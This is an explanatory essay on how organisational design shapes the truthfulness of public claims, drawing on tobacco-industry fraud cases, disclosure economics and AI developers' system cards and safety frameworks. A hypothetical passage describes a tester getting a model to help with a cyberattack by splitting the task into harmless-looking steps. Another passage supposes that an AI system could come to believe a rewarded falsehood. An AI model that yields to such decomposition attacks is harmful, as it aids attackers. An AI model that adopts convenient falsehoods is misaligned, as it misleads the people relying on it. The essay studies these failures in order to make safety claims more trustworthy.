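# Honest organisations: how institutional design affects the truthfulness of public claims

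## What it means for an organisation to be honest

An organisation is honest to the extent that its public statements, and what it leaves out of them, give outsiders a true picture of what its members know. Outsiders routinely rely on claims they can seldom check, such as that a drug works, that a car engine is clean, or that an AI model is safe to release. Much of the evidence on how such claims come to be false or misleading is from older industries, where lawsuits have made companies' internal files public.

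In 1971 Joseph Cullman III, president of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, denied in a television interview that cigarettes posed a health hazard to pregnant women or their infants. His denial contradicted what Helmut Wakeham, the company's vice president for research, had told him two years earlier. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted the episode in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), when it largely upheld a finding of fraud against the main American cigarette makers.

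### Five kinds of failure

Cullman's denial was a lie. In *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, the philosopher Säde Hormio (2022) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is untrue but wants the audience to believe, and applies the same definition to groups. Lies are the easiest failure to condemn, but they are risky for the liar, and an organisation has several safer ways to leave the public with a false belief.

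A misleading statement produces a false belief, whether or not its words are literally false. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, invents a firm called Nicotella whose new e-cigarette has a battery that can explode. The board hides the fault and tells its marketing staff to claim only that the smoke is safe. This is true, but customers conclude that the device is safe too. Real cigarette makers did something similar with "light" brands. Smokers who switched to them took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in no less tar. In court the companies argued that "light" was literally true because it only put numerical tar ratings into words. The D.C. Circuit answered that a literally true statement can still be fraud, and that this one was not even true, since some light brands had more tar than regular brands from the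 same company.

Selective disclosure means publishing the favourable part of what one knows and withholding the rest. William Farone, a scientist who spent eighteen years at Philip Morris, testified that his colleagues and supervisors tried to restrict public acknowledgement that smokers compensated for weaker cigarettes. The industry understood this effect better than government scientists did, but it advertised low tar figures without disclosing that they meant little because of compensation.

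An organisation can also take care not to find out. If it never runs the test, it can say quite sincerely that it has no evidence of harm. Cooper, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Behavior*, count this as dishonesty. They argue that a fully honest person, group or organisation must seek the truth as well as speak it, and must help others to understand it. Research has mostly passed over the seeking part: of the 169 empirical articles they reviewed, 111 dealt with accurate reporting as against lying, cheating or theft, and only six with the search for accurate information. The cigarette makers' internal papers on secondhand smoke show the motive at work. Company officials regarded in-house research on the subject as sensitive, partly because it might produce unfavourable results. (They already believed that secondhand smoke was harmful, so theirs is not a pure case of chosen ignorance.)

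The fifth failure is making a promise and later dropping it. In January 1954 the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page newspaper advertisement promising to fund objective research into every aspect of tobacco and health. According to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, they went on to fund research programmes directed by company lawyers and aimed at favourable results. Perhaps nobody ever meant to keep that promise, in which case it was closer to a lie. But a sincere promise can also mislead years later, if the organisation has quietly stopped keeping it and the public still relies on it.

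### Why honest members are not enough

An organisation can publish a falsehood even when everyone in it is sincere. The tobacco case is simpler, because the courts inferred that the executives knew what their scientists knew.

Suppose an AI company has a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in English and 60% in other languages. The testers know both figures, and the sales team knows that half of all requests arrive in other languages. The press officer has seen only the English result and writes that the filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If dangerous requests follow the same split, the true share is about 80%, but nobody in the company has worked this out. No one lied, but the press officer wrote the statement without the full evidence, and it was nobody's job to combine what each group knew.

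*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems say, mentions a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. The paper suggests that one might say the company has lied even though she has not. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey takes the same view of groups in general, according to a review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

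The law is more restrictive. The D.C. Circuit held that a company's intent to defraud depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and it doubted that a court could establish intent by adding together what different employees knew. But it allowed courts to infer that a top executive meant to deceive the public if the executive's public statements contradict the company's research and internal memoranda accepting that research, even if the executive never received the memoranda. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough to establish intent. The imaginary press officer would probably still escape liability, because they had no reason to suspect the number was wrong.

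Hormio looks for a test of honesty that does not depend on one person's state of mind. Her example is from 2019, when the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. He may have believed it, but the agency's own scientists had written otherwise in reports for years. On her account, an expert organisation's statement is honest only if it meets two conditions. It must not conflict with what the organisation knows, or with what its relevant specialists believe, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason for the change. The organisation must also have gathered its evidence in good faith. These conditions seem right, but outsiders can apply them only when they can see what the specialists think, and company scientists often cannot make their views public in reports as the agency's scientists did.

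Defining an organisation's honesty by what outsiders end up believing avoids the argument over whether a group can lie. The drawback is that an organisation that means well but explains itself badly counts as less honest. Cooper and colleagues accept this, judging a communicator both by its intentions and by whether the audience understands. For a reader deciding whether to trust a safety claim, that understanding matters more than the organisation's intentions.

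### Control over the evidence itself

The five failures concern how what an organisation tells the public relates to what it knows. A firm can also influence what knowledge exists in the first place. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and sort the harmful practices into four kinds. The tobacco record contains an example of each.

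- Information generation is influence over what research people do and how they do it. The cigarette makers' lawyer-directed research programmes belong here.
- Information visibility is control over who sees the results, inside the firm as well as outside. The companies suppressed research on the addictiveness of nicotine.
- Perceived credibility concerns how far people trust the evidence. A body called Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco paid for it, the industry's law firm ran it, and the bills went through the law firm to hide the connection.
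- Information acknowledgement is the avoidance of any admission that a risk exists. Twenty-eight years after scientists at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds had called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes well established, the company was still describing the link between smoking and disease as an open controversy.

Influence over what evidence is produced is probably the hardest of these for outsiders to detect. A firm that has arranged for only reassuring studies to exist can publish every one, hide nothing and employ nobody who knows better. A rule against lying would not prevent this. The remedies Ezell and Bucknall list therefore go well beyond punishing false statements. They include moving risk assessments outside the firm, limiting confidentiality, protecting people who report risks, and requiring firms to run certain experiments.

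### The negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues met a version of the same problem in AI systems. They separate two properties, each of which should hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

They would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty. It is often unclear what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything, but a third party can check its statements against the facts. A rule about belief also has a loophole. If developers reward a system both for honesty and for saying some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy them by coming to believe the falsehood. A company uses the same loophole when it avoids an experiment that might produce awkward results.

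Nobody knows the truth about everything, so the paper relaxes the demand for truth in two ways. A statement is a suspected falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false, with a threshold that varies by context. Even a claim that is more than 50% likely to be true can count as one if the speaker expressed far more confidence than the evidence allowed. A suspected falsehood is negligent if the speaker could feasibly have recognised the problem at the time. The speaker's motive is irrelevant.

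One proposed test for negligence uses accuracy scores. Evaluators who have all the evidence, including whatever came to light later, score a statement between 0 and 1, and a benchmark group of AI systems with limited resources scores it too. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a claim that the evaluators put at 0.1 and the benchmark systems at 0.8 is an excusable mistake, because a competent speaker would have been fooled as well. If the benchmark systems had put it at 0.2, the claim would be negligent. The test does not take into account how capable the particular speaker was, since otherwise companies would gain by deploying systems that seem weak.

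Much of this applies to firms, especially the part about belief. An evaluator can judge a claim by the information to which the speaker had easy access, or which others should have supplied, without finding the employee who knew. For a company, that information is naturally what its files contain and its staff know. The press officer's 99% therefore counts as a negligent falsehood, because one conversation with the testers would have corrected it. Evans and colleagues suggest treating an AI system's broken promise about its own behaviour as negligent unless something unexpected made the promise much harder to keep, and the same rule would suit a company's published commitments.

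The comparison group is harder to apply to companies. An evaluator can put the same question to many AI systems in near-identical circumstances, but cannot do that with companies. The paper acknowledges that comparison fails when all the systems in a field share the same incentives and make the same false claims. This could also be a problem when comparing the companies that build the most advanced AI, because there are only a few of them. The paper suggests that evaluators could instead build their own comparison system. The nearest equivalent for a company is an outside expert with access to the same internal evidence, which amounts to a third-party audit.

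Omission is the larger gap, because the standard covers only false statements and nearly always leaves the speaker free to stay silent. Users of a conversational AI can fill the gap by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an independent auditor would find the last answer misleading. A company can decline to answer, and although its silence is sometimes informative, selective disclosure still meets the standard. A strict standard might even encourage companies to stay silent or bury every claim in caveats, a risk also raised for AI systems.

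### What AI developers publish, and their reasons to shade it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make most of their public claims about safety in a few kinds of document. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. It often includes benchmark scores, which record how well the model did on a fixed set of tasks. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists what these policies usually contain: the level of ability at which a risk becomes severe, protection of the model against theft, limits on its use, and conditions under which the company would halt release or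 development.

Incident reports are the least settled of these documents. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. It distinguishes this from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Companies also publish accounts of misuse, which differ from both. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, noted OpenAI's regular and detailed reports about malicious users it had banned, but found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

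Each kind of document can mislead in its own way. An accurate benchmark score can mislead if the tasks resemble nothing that users do. A system card can be selective because the developer chooses which tests to describe. A safety framework consists largely of promises, which the company may not keep. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice, and complained that the frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for action. Such vagueness is harmful because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a commitment that has no measurable threshold.

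An AI developer has reason to overstate its models' abilities, because capable models attract customers, investors and staff. But it also has reason to find that a model falls just short of the threshold for dangerous ability in its own safety framework, because crossing it would require costly safeguards or a halt. A half-hearted test can produce that finding without anyone writing anything false, so some frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

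AI companies can have reasons both to understate and to overstate the dangers of their technology. Two sources point towards understatement. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, argues that competition pushes companies to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety work, and that development is so opaque that outsiders can hardly judge the resulting safety claims. *Smokescreen*, an AI Frontiers article that compares the AI and tobacco industries, adds that AI companies do a large share of all AI safety research and have become less open about the results. But emphasising danger can also serve a company. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that they described risk as expansive and urgent while presenting the companies as its proactive stewards, in a way that limited outside oversight.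 The study is an interpretive reading of language and does not establish that any company exaggerated a risk, but it suggests that doing so might help a company limit outside oversight.

The cigarette makers' statements about health all understated the harm, so a wary reader could have corrected for them in one direction. No single correction works for an AI developer's statements. A reader who assumes that a company's benchmark scores overstate its model's abilities may need to assume the opposite about the company's reported results on tests for dangerous abilities.

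## When outsiders can believe a claim or read a silence

A reader who cannot correct a company's statements by a fixed amount can still ask whether anyone could check a statement and what the company would lose if it turned out to be false. Economists have studied both questions since the early 1980s, mostly with simple mathematical models of a seller who knows more than the buyer. The models leave a lot out, but they give definite answers about when to believe a claim and what to infer from a company's silence.

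### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. For example, a careless company can publish "We take safety extremely seriously" as easily as a careful company can.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a sender's message can convey when the sender and the receiver want partly different things. In their model the sender knows the truth, and the receiver acts on the message in a way that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

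Suppose an AI model's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and its developer wants the public to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. Exact reporting cannot last, because if the public believed exact figures, a developer with a score of 50 would announce 60, and the public would learn to discount its claims. The developer can sustain a vaguer report, such as "low" for any score under 30 and "high" for any score above it. The public's best guess is then 15 when it hears "low" and 65 when it hears "high". A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one word to the other. Below 30, saying "low" brings the public's guess closer to what the developer wants it to believe, and above 30, saying "high" does. The developer therefore gains nothing by misreporting,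 but the public learns only whether the score is above or below 30.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, gives the general rule for this case. Let b be the gap between the truth and what the sender wants people to believe, on a scale from 0 to 1. The boundaries between the intervals must satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. It follows that N intervals fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a gap of 1 point out of 100 the sender can use seven different messages. A gap of 5 points allows three and a gap of 10 allows two. At 25 points or more there is only one message left, so the public learns nothing. Because the intervals widen towards the top, an admission of a poor result is also more precise than a boast about a good one.

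Most companies would like the public to think as well of them as possible, whatever the truth. If outsiders can't check a claim about a single quality and lying carries no penalty, the claim is worthless, because every company would say whatever impressed people most. Comparisons can be more believable. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, whose values to the buyer are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer will take at most one, and the seller does not care which. The seller can believably say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a developer might be believable when it says which of its two models is more dependable, even if nobody should believe its claim that both are dependable. This relies on the developer being indifferent between the two sales, and it is unclear whether such results hold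 when the seller has even a slight preference.

*Markets for Rhetorical Services*, a paper on the business of persuasion, recounts how American patent medicine advertising lost the public's trust. Pamphlets for Dr. Shoop's Restorative, which contained many outright lies, at first increased demand for the tonics. Customers then learned that any firm could make fantastic claims, whatever the quality of its product. Advertising flooded the market, and scepticism grew until the American advertising market essentially collapsed. Presumably makers of good tonics then found it harder to advertise too.

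### Why silence can give a firm away

Cheap talk is one extreme. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the opposite extreme, models in which a firm can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it discloses. These models lead to a much more optimistic conclusion.

In a simple example, many firms sell products whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, so any firm above 50 would gain by disclosing its score. Once those firms have disclosed, the average of the silent ones is 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. Eventually only a firm with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing,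 and buyers correctly take silence as a sign of the worst quality.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford. Let P be the price that buyers pay for a silent firm. Only firms worth less than P prefer to stay silent, so the average silent firm is worth less than P, and buyers are overpaying. They stop overpaying only when P falls to the lowest possible firm value.

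The argument holds even when there is only one seller. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie. A buyer who sees "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". In general, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. Readers can treat AI companies' reports the same way. If a developer writes that its model scored "above 70%" on a safety test, 71% is a better guess than 90%.

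*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any data the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The result requires that communication is free and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

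Grossman modelled a seller who will never deal with the buyer again, because such a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead. Even this seller cannot fool a rational buyer. If the real world worked this way, a law against lying would be enough, and governments would not need to require disclosure.

But the result depends on claims that others can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, where the meaning of "best" is unclear. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's boast, while "Our model refused 940 of these 1,000 published requests" is closer to the diamond's weight, at least if outsiders can run the same requests on the same model.

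A warranty can substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to check but failure is easy to see. A car's construction is hard to describe, but anybody can tell when the car breaks down. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers suspect that the car is bad. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any damage its model causes. The promise would mean little for the largest risks, because the harm could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*).

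### Why firms stay silent anyway

Firms often withhold information without the public assuming the worst, so some of the conditions for unravelling must often fail. One reason is that disclosure is rarely free. A firm may have to pay for verification, or it may reveal something useful to competitors. Smith sets out the standard model, in which disclosure has a fixed cost c and a firm discloses only if its quality is above a threshold T that satisfies

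T − c = average quality of the firms below T.

When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, firms below the disclosure threshold T have an average quality of T/2. A firm at T would gain T/2 by proving its quality, which just equals the cost of proof, c, so T = 2c. If proof costs the equivalent of 10 points, every firm below 20 stays silent, and if it costs 50 or more, no firm discloses. Buyers still judge silent firms correctly on average, but they can't tell a firm at 19 from a firm at 1. An AI developer might stay silent for a similar reason, since a detailed account of its safeguards could help competitors or attackers.

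A firm may also have no evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information whose release would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the explanation that later writers took up, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

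Suppose half the firms have evidence of their quality and half have none. Measure quality from 0 to 1, again spread evenly, and let t be the threshold below which a firm with evidence stays silent. There are two groups of silent firms:

- Firms without evidence make up 1/2 of all firms, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Firms hiding bad results make up t/2 of all firms, and their average quality is t/2.

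The average quality of all silent firms is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t).

A firm whose quality is exactly at the threshold t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the average quality of silent firms must equal t. Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Buyers therefore value every silent firm at 0.41. Firms with evidence that their quality is below 0.41 gain by staying silent, since their true average is about 0.21. Firms with no evidence lose, since their true average is 0.5.

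If the share of firms without evidence is p instead of one half, the same steps give t = √p ÷ (1 + √p). The share of silent firms that are hiding something is 1 − √p.

| Firms with no evidence | Firms with evidence stay silent below (0–100 scale) | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Even a small chance that a silent firm honestly has no evidence lets other firms hide many bad results. If only one firm in a hundred lacks evidence, firms with results in the bottom 9% of the scale can still hide them. Outsiders can infer more from silence when they know the evidence exists, for example because a law required the test or the firm announced it in advance.

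Smith thinks the model may suit drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times investors cannot predict. It suits profit forecasts less well, because a firm nearly always knows something about its own earnings. AI developers can be in either position. If a company's safety framework commits it to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the system card omits the result, readers have good reason to suspect the worst. If nobody outside the company knew about a test, readers cannot tell that its result is missing.

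The model assumes that firms are ignorant only by chance, but a firm can also choose ignorance by never running the test. When many firms choose not to test, p rises, and a firm that tested and disliked the result can more easily hide it by staying silent.

### Audiences that trust silence too much

Unravelling also depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory with a simple game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then had to act. Senders also stated what they believed receivers would do, and receivers stated what they believed senders had withheld.

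Senders in the game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information because they expected to get away with it. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out unless they got repeated feedback.

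Feedback matters because it lets buyers correct their estimates of silent firms. In the earlier example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure is free and provable. If buyers value a silent firm at 50, every firm below 50 stays silent, and the true average of the silent firms is 25. If buyers assume 30, the true average is 15. The true average is always half of what buyers assume. Buyers who see it after each round can cut their estimate from 50 to 25, then to 12.5, and so approach zero through experience instead of logic. Buyers who never see it can keep overvaluing silent firms.

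The public gets little feedback of this kind about the safety of AI models. Askell and colleagues warn that if consumers have to judge a system by its failures after release, both they and bystanders are exposed to harm in the meantime, which is especially worrying if the harm is irreversible. Reading a system card is very different from playing a laboratory game, and professional analysts may do better than the receivers in the experiment. Still, most readers of a system card probably won't notice which tests the developer left out, let alone assume that those tests went badly.

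### When a lie pays

Real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that managers may fear lawsuits if they withhold it, or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Both motives are also relevant to outright lying, which the models assume does not happen.

A firm that cares only about money will lie when

gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty.

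Suppose a false safety claim would bring a developer $50 million in extra profit, the chance of detection is 10%, and the penalty, in fines, damages or lost business, is $200 million. The expected penalty is only $20 million, so the lie is profitable. It would become unprofitable if the penalty rose above $500 million or the chance of detection rose above 25%.

A company cannot pay a penalty larger than what it owns. If a company worth $5 billion can gain $1 billion from a lie, no penalty will deter it unless the chance of detection is at least 20%. Better detection may therefore be the only way to deter the largest lies, which is much of the case for auditors and whistleblowers.

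Firms can make the same calculation about silence. Dye (2013) assumes that a firm weighs the costs and benefits of disclosure even when the law requires it, and relates the firm's choice to the size of the damages and the probability that someone eventually detects what it withheld. Heavier penalties can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if they later find that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of detection go up. This is probably because buyers will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent if they expect compensation for a withheld estimate. A fine paid to the government instead of the buyers would not have this effect.

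The condition also assumes that nobody in a company has a conscience. Askell and colleagues use the same simplification, but call it a worst case and do not find it plausible. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

### What a good name is worth

A company that hopes to sell to the same customers again has a reason to be honest even where no court would punish dishonesty. The classic model comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of producing one more unit, and they keep quality high to protect those profits. A firm with no future profits to protect therefore has little to lose by cheating.

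Suppose customers' trust brings a company an extra $20 million a year indefinitely. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, that income is worth $200 million today. If a lie has a 50% chance of coming out within the year, and exposure would destroy that trust for good, the expected loss is $100 million. The company does better to be honest unless the lie would bring in more than $100 million.

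Now suppose the lie would help to close a funding round worth $500 million to the company. The expected loss is the same, but the gain is five times as large as that loss. A shorter time horizon also makes lying more attractive. If the company believes that the next two years will decide who dominates the market, and that customers' trust will hardly matter afterwards, the extra profit at stake is worth only about $35 million. With the same 50% chance of exposure, any lie that gains more than about $17 million is worth telling. Slow exposure also makes reputation a weaker deterrent, because the company keeps collecting the extra profit until the truth comes out.

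AI developers may be in this position when one release matters far more than later ones. Askell and colleagues argue that if AI progress is fast enough, responsible development becomes more like a game that companies play only once, which reduces their incentive to cooperate. If progress comes in sudden leaps, one system might give a company such a large advantage that customers' later reactions would hardly matter. But a company that expects years of steady competition has much more to lose from a reputation for false claims.

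### Competitors who would each take more care

Competitors, as well as customers and regulators, read a developer's safety claims, and may decide how careful to be based on what they believe. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, describe responsible development as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each may gain by rushing.

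Take two developers. Let p be the probability that one of them assigns to the other's taking care. Its payoff is a if both take care, b if it takes care alone, c if it rushes while the other takes care, and d if both rush. It should take care when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the condition holds when p is above 2/3. Each developer would like both to be careful, but will be careful only if it is fairly sure the other will be too. If a developer loses less by being careful alone, so that b is 2 instead of 0, a probability above 1/2 is enough. If both rushing is worse for everyone, so that d is 1 instead of 4 and b is still 0, the probability need only be above 1/3.

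Assurance does not always help. If c is 12, a developer does better by rushing even when it is certain that its competitor will take care, and honest reporting will not change this. An expected penalty of 5 for rushing would change it, because each developer would then do better by taking care whatever the other did. So it matters a great deal whether companies would really prefer a careful industry. In the paper's view many would, although this view comes from inside the industry. The paper also limits its argument to cases where the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledges that latecomers often do better.

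Assurance is hard to give in the cases where it could help. In the first example, a developer that is rushing earns 8 if its competitor takes care and 4 if the competitor also rushes. A rushing developer therefore wants its competitor to believe that it is careful, just as a careful one does. Both will say they are careful, so the competitor can't tell from the statement which kind of developer it faces.

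A published promise can pose a similar difficulty. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. (The term usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) Askell and colleagues cite this promise as a way to avoid a harmful race. But a competitor would find it hard to rely on, because it leaves open who decides whether another project is safety-conscious or close enough.

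A careful developer that keeps its methods secret for good commercial reasons may also look the same to outsiders as a careless one. Its competitors then lower their estimate of p and may start to rush. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend selective openness, such as explaining release decisions, letting outsiders visit the laboratory or paying people who find flaws. They suggest increasing openness gradually, so that neither side risks much at each step. Trust can then encourage more trust, but distrust can spread in the same way if one company visibly stops trusting another.

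Two American industries suggest that mutual promises work better when an authority backs them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. The chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. According to Askell and colleagues, people generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. Two cases cannot prove that the regulator's backing made the difference, since the industries differ in many other ways.

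In 2020 Miles Brundage and a large group of colleagues published a paper on verifiable claims, based on the idea that developers earn trust by letting others check what they say. His later essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US presidential election, argues that without good evidence that others are behaving safely, companies and countries will cut corners for fear of falling behind. By "benignness" he means that a system or organisation poses no significant danger to third parties. Among other things, outsiders should have high confidence that a developer's statements about its risk testing and safeguards are complete as well as accurate. Requiring completeness would rule out selective disclosure, which a standard of accuracy alone allows.

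The main difficulty is that the evidence could expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage points out that arms control has dealt with this before. Adversaries have inspected each other's nuclear weapon facilities under carefully designed rules, and inspectors visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' intellectual property. For AI, he proposes neutral auditors who confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence. He also favours laws that require every company to share certain information, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by going first.

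The comparison with arms control has limits. Inspectors can try to track the computing hardware that large AI projects need, much as they can count missiles. It is much harder to verify how thoroughly a company tested a model, or whether it would have delayed the release if the results had been bad. Brundage mentions that a laboratory could deceive its auditors by choosing which model to show them. He also judged that no testing before release had yet come close to the standard he describes.

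## How bad news is lost or altered inside an organisation

In a company, the person who finds a fault rarely writes the public statement, and news of the fault usually has to pass through several managers to reach the person who does. It can be lost on the way even if none of them means to deceive the public. Economic models of disclosure leave this out because they treat a firm as one person who knows the results and chooses what to reveal.

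### One finding on its way to the public

Suppose a tester at an AI company tries to get a new model to help with a cyberattack. The model refuses all 200 requests that ask for help directly. But when the tester splits the task into harmless-looking steps, the model gives usable help in 18 of 60 attempts, or 30%. The company plans to release the model in five weeks.

The tester reports both figures to a team leader, who doubts that many attackers would go to such trouble and so combines the figures. The reported failure rate is now 18 in 260, or about 7%. The head of testing wonders whether a newer version of the model has the same weakness and asks for a repeat, which takes three weeks. By then the release is close, and the head of testing sends the product executive a one-page summary of twelve risk areas, in which the entry for cyberattacks reads "minor issues, fixes under way". The product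 executive tells the chief executive that testing found no reason for delay. The chief executive passes this on to the communications staff, who write in the system card that the model refuses the great majority of requests for help with cyberattacks.

Everyone here could defend what they did. The pooled figure is correct, repeating a test is good practice, and a summary has to leave things out. But together they softened, delayed and finally omitted the finding, so the public never learns that a patient attacker succeeds 30% of the time.

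Small losses at each level of an organisation compound. If each of five levels passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, about 33% (0.8⁵) reaches the top.

| Share passed on at each level | Arrives after 2 levels | After 3 levels | After 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |

Good news is probably more likely to reach the top. If testers make ten favourable and ten unfavourable findings, and the chief executive hears all the favourable ones but only about three of the unfavourable ones, a model that passed half its tests will seem to have passed about three quarters. An experienced chief executive might guess that two thirds of the bad news is missing, but would still not know which findings were missing.

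The percentages are invented, and real losses probably vary more. A very serious finding may be harder to ignore, or it may meet more resistance because it threatens more people's plans. One manager who blocks everything about cyberattacks does more damage than five who each lose a little information.

Some leaders prefer not to hear bad news. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which they say top managers deliberately ignored a fraudulent method of making emissions seem lower. Subordinates who see that a manager never asks about a subject have little reason to raise it.

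A 2023 forum post about AI companies, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, describes a milder version from its author's time as a manager. Managers knew the right decision but put it off because the conversations about it felt awkward and tense. The post also relays a former laboratory worker's account of research on dangerous germs, in which leaders tried to argue for the lowest safety category they could get for their laboratory. This is opinion and second-hand anecdote, but the laboratory's situation clearly resembles that of a company that must decide whether its model has crossed a danger threshold.

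### Experiments on lying together

Working in a group won't necessarily make people less honest, since their colleagues can see what they do and may object. Several experiments, mostly using dice and small sums of money, have tested whether people lie more together than alone.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put students in Germany into pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported the number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played twenty rounds, and each version of the game had twenty pairs.

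Honest pairs would match in one round in six (16.7%). The actual pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds. People who played both parts alone reported a match in 55%, so they also lied, but less often. Half of the second players claimed a match in all twenty rounds, which would almost never happen by chance.

The players seemed to influence each other. In five pairs the first player reported a six every time, and all five partners always reported a match. In the other fifteen pairs, only five partners always reported a match. The sample is small, but a repeat of the experiment in Britain found a similar pattern.

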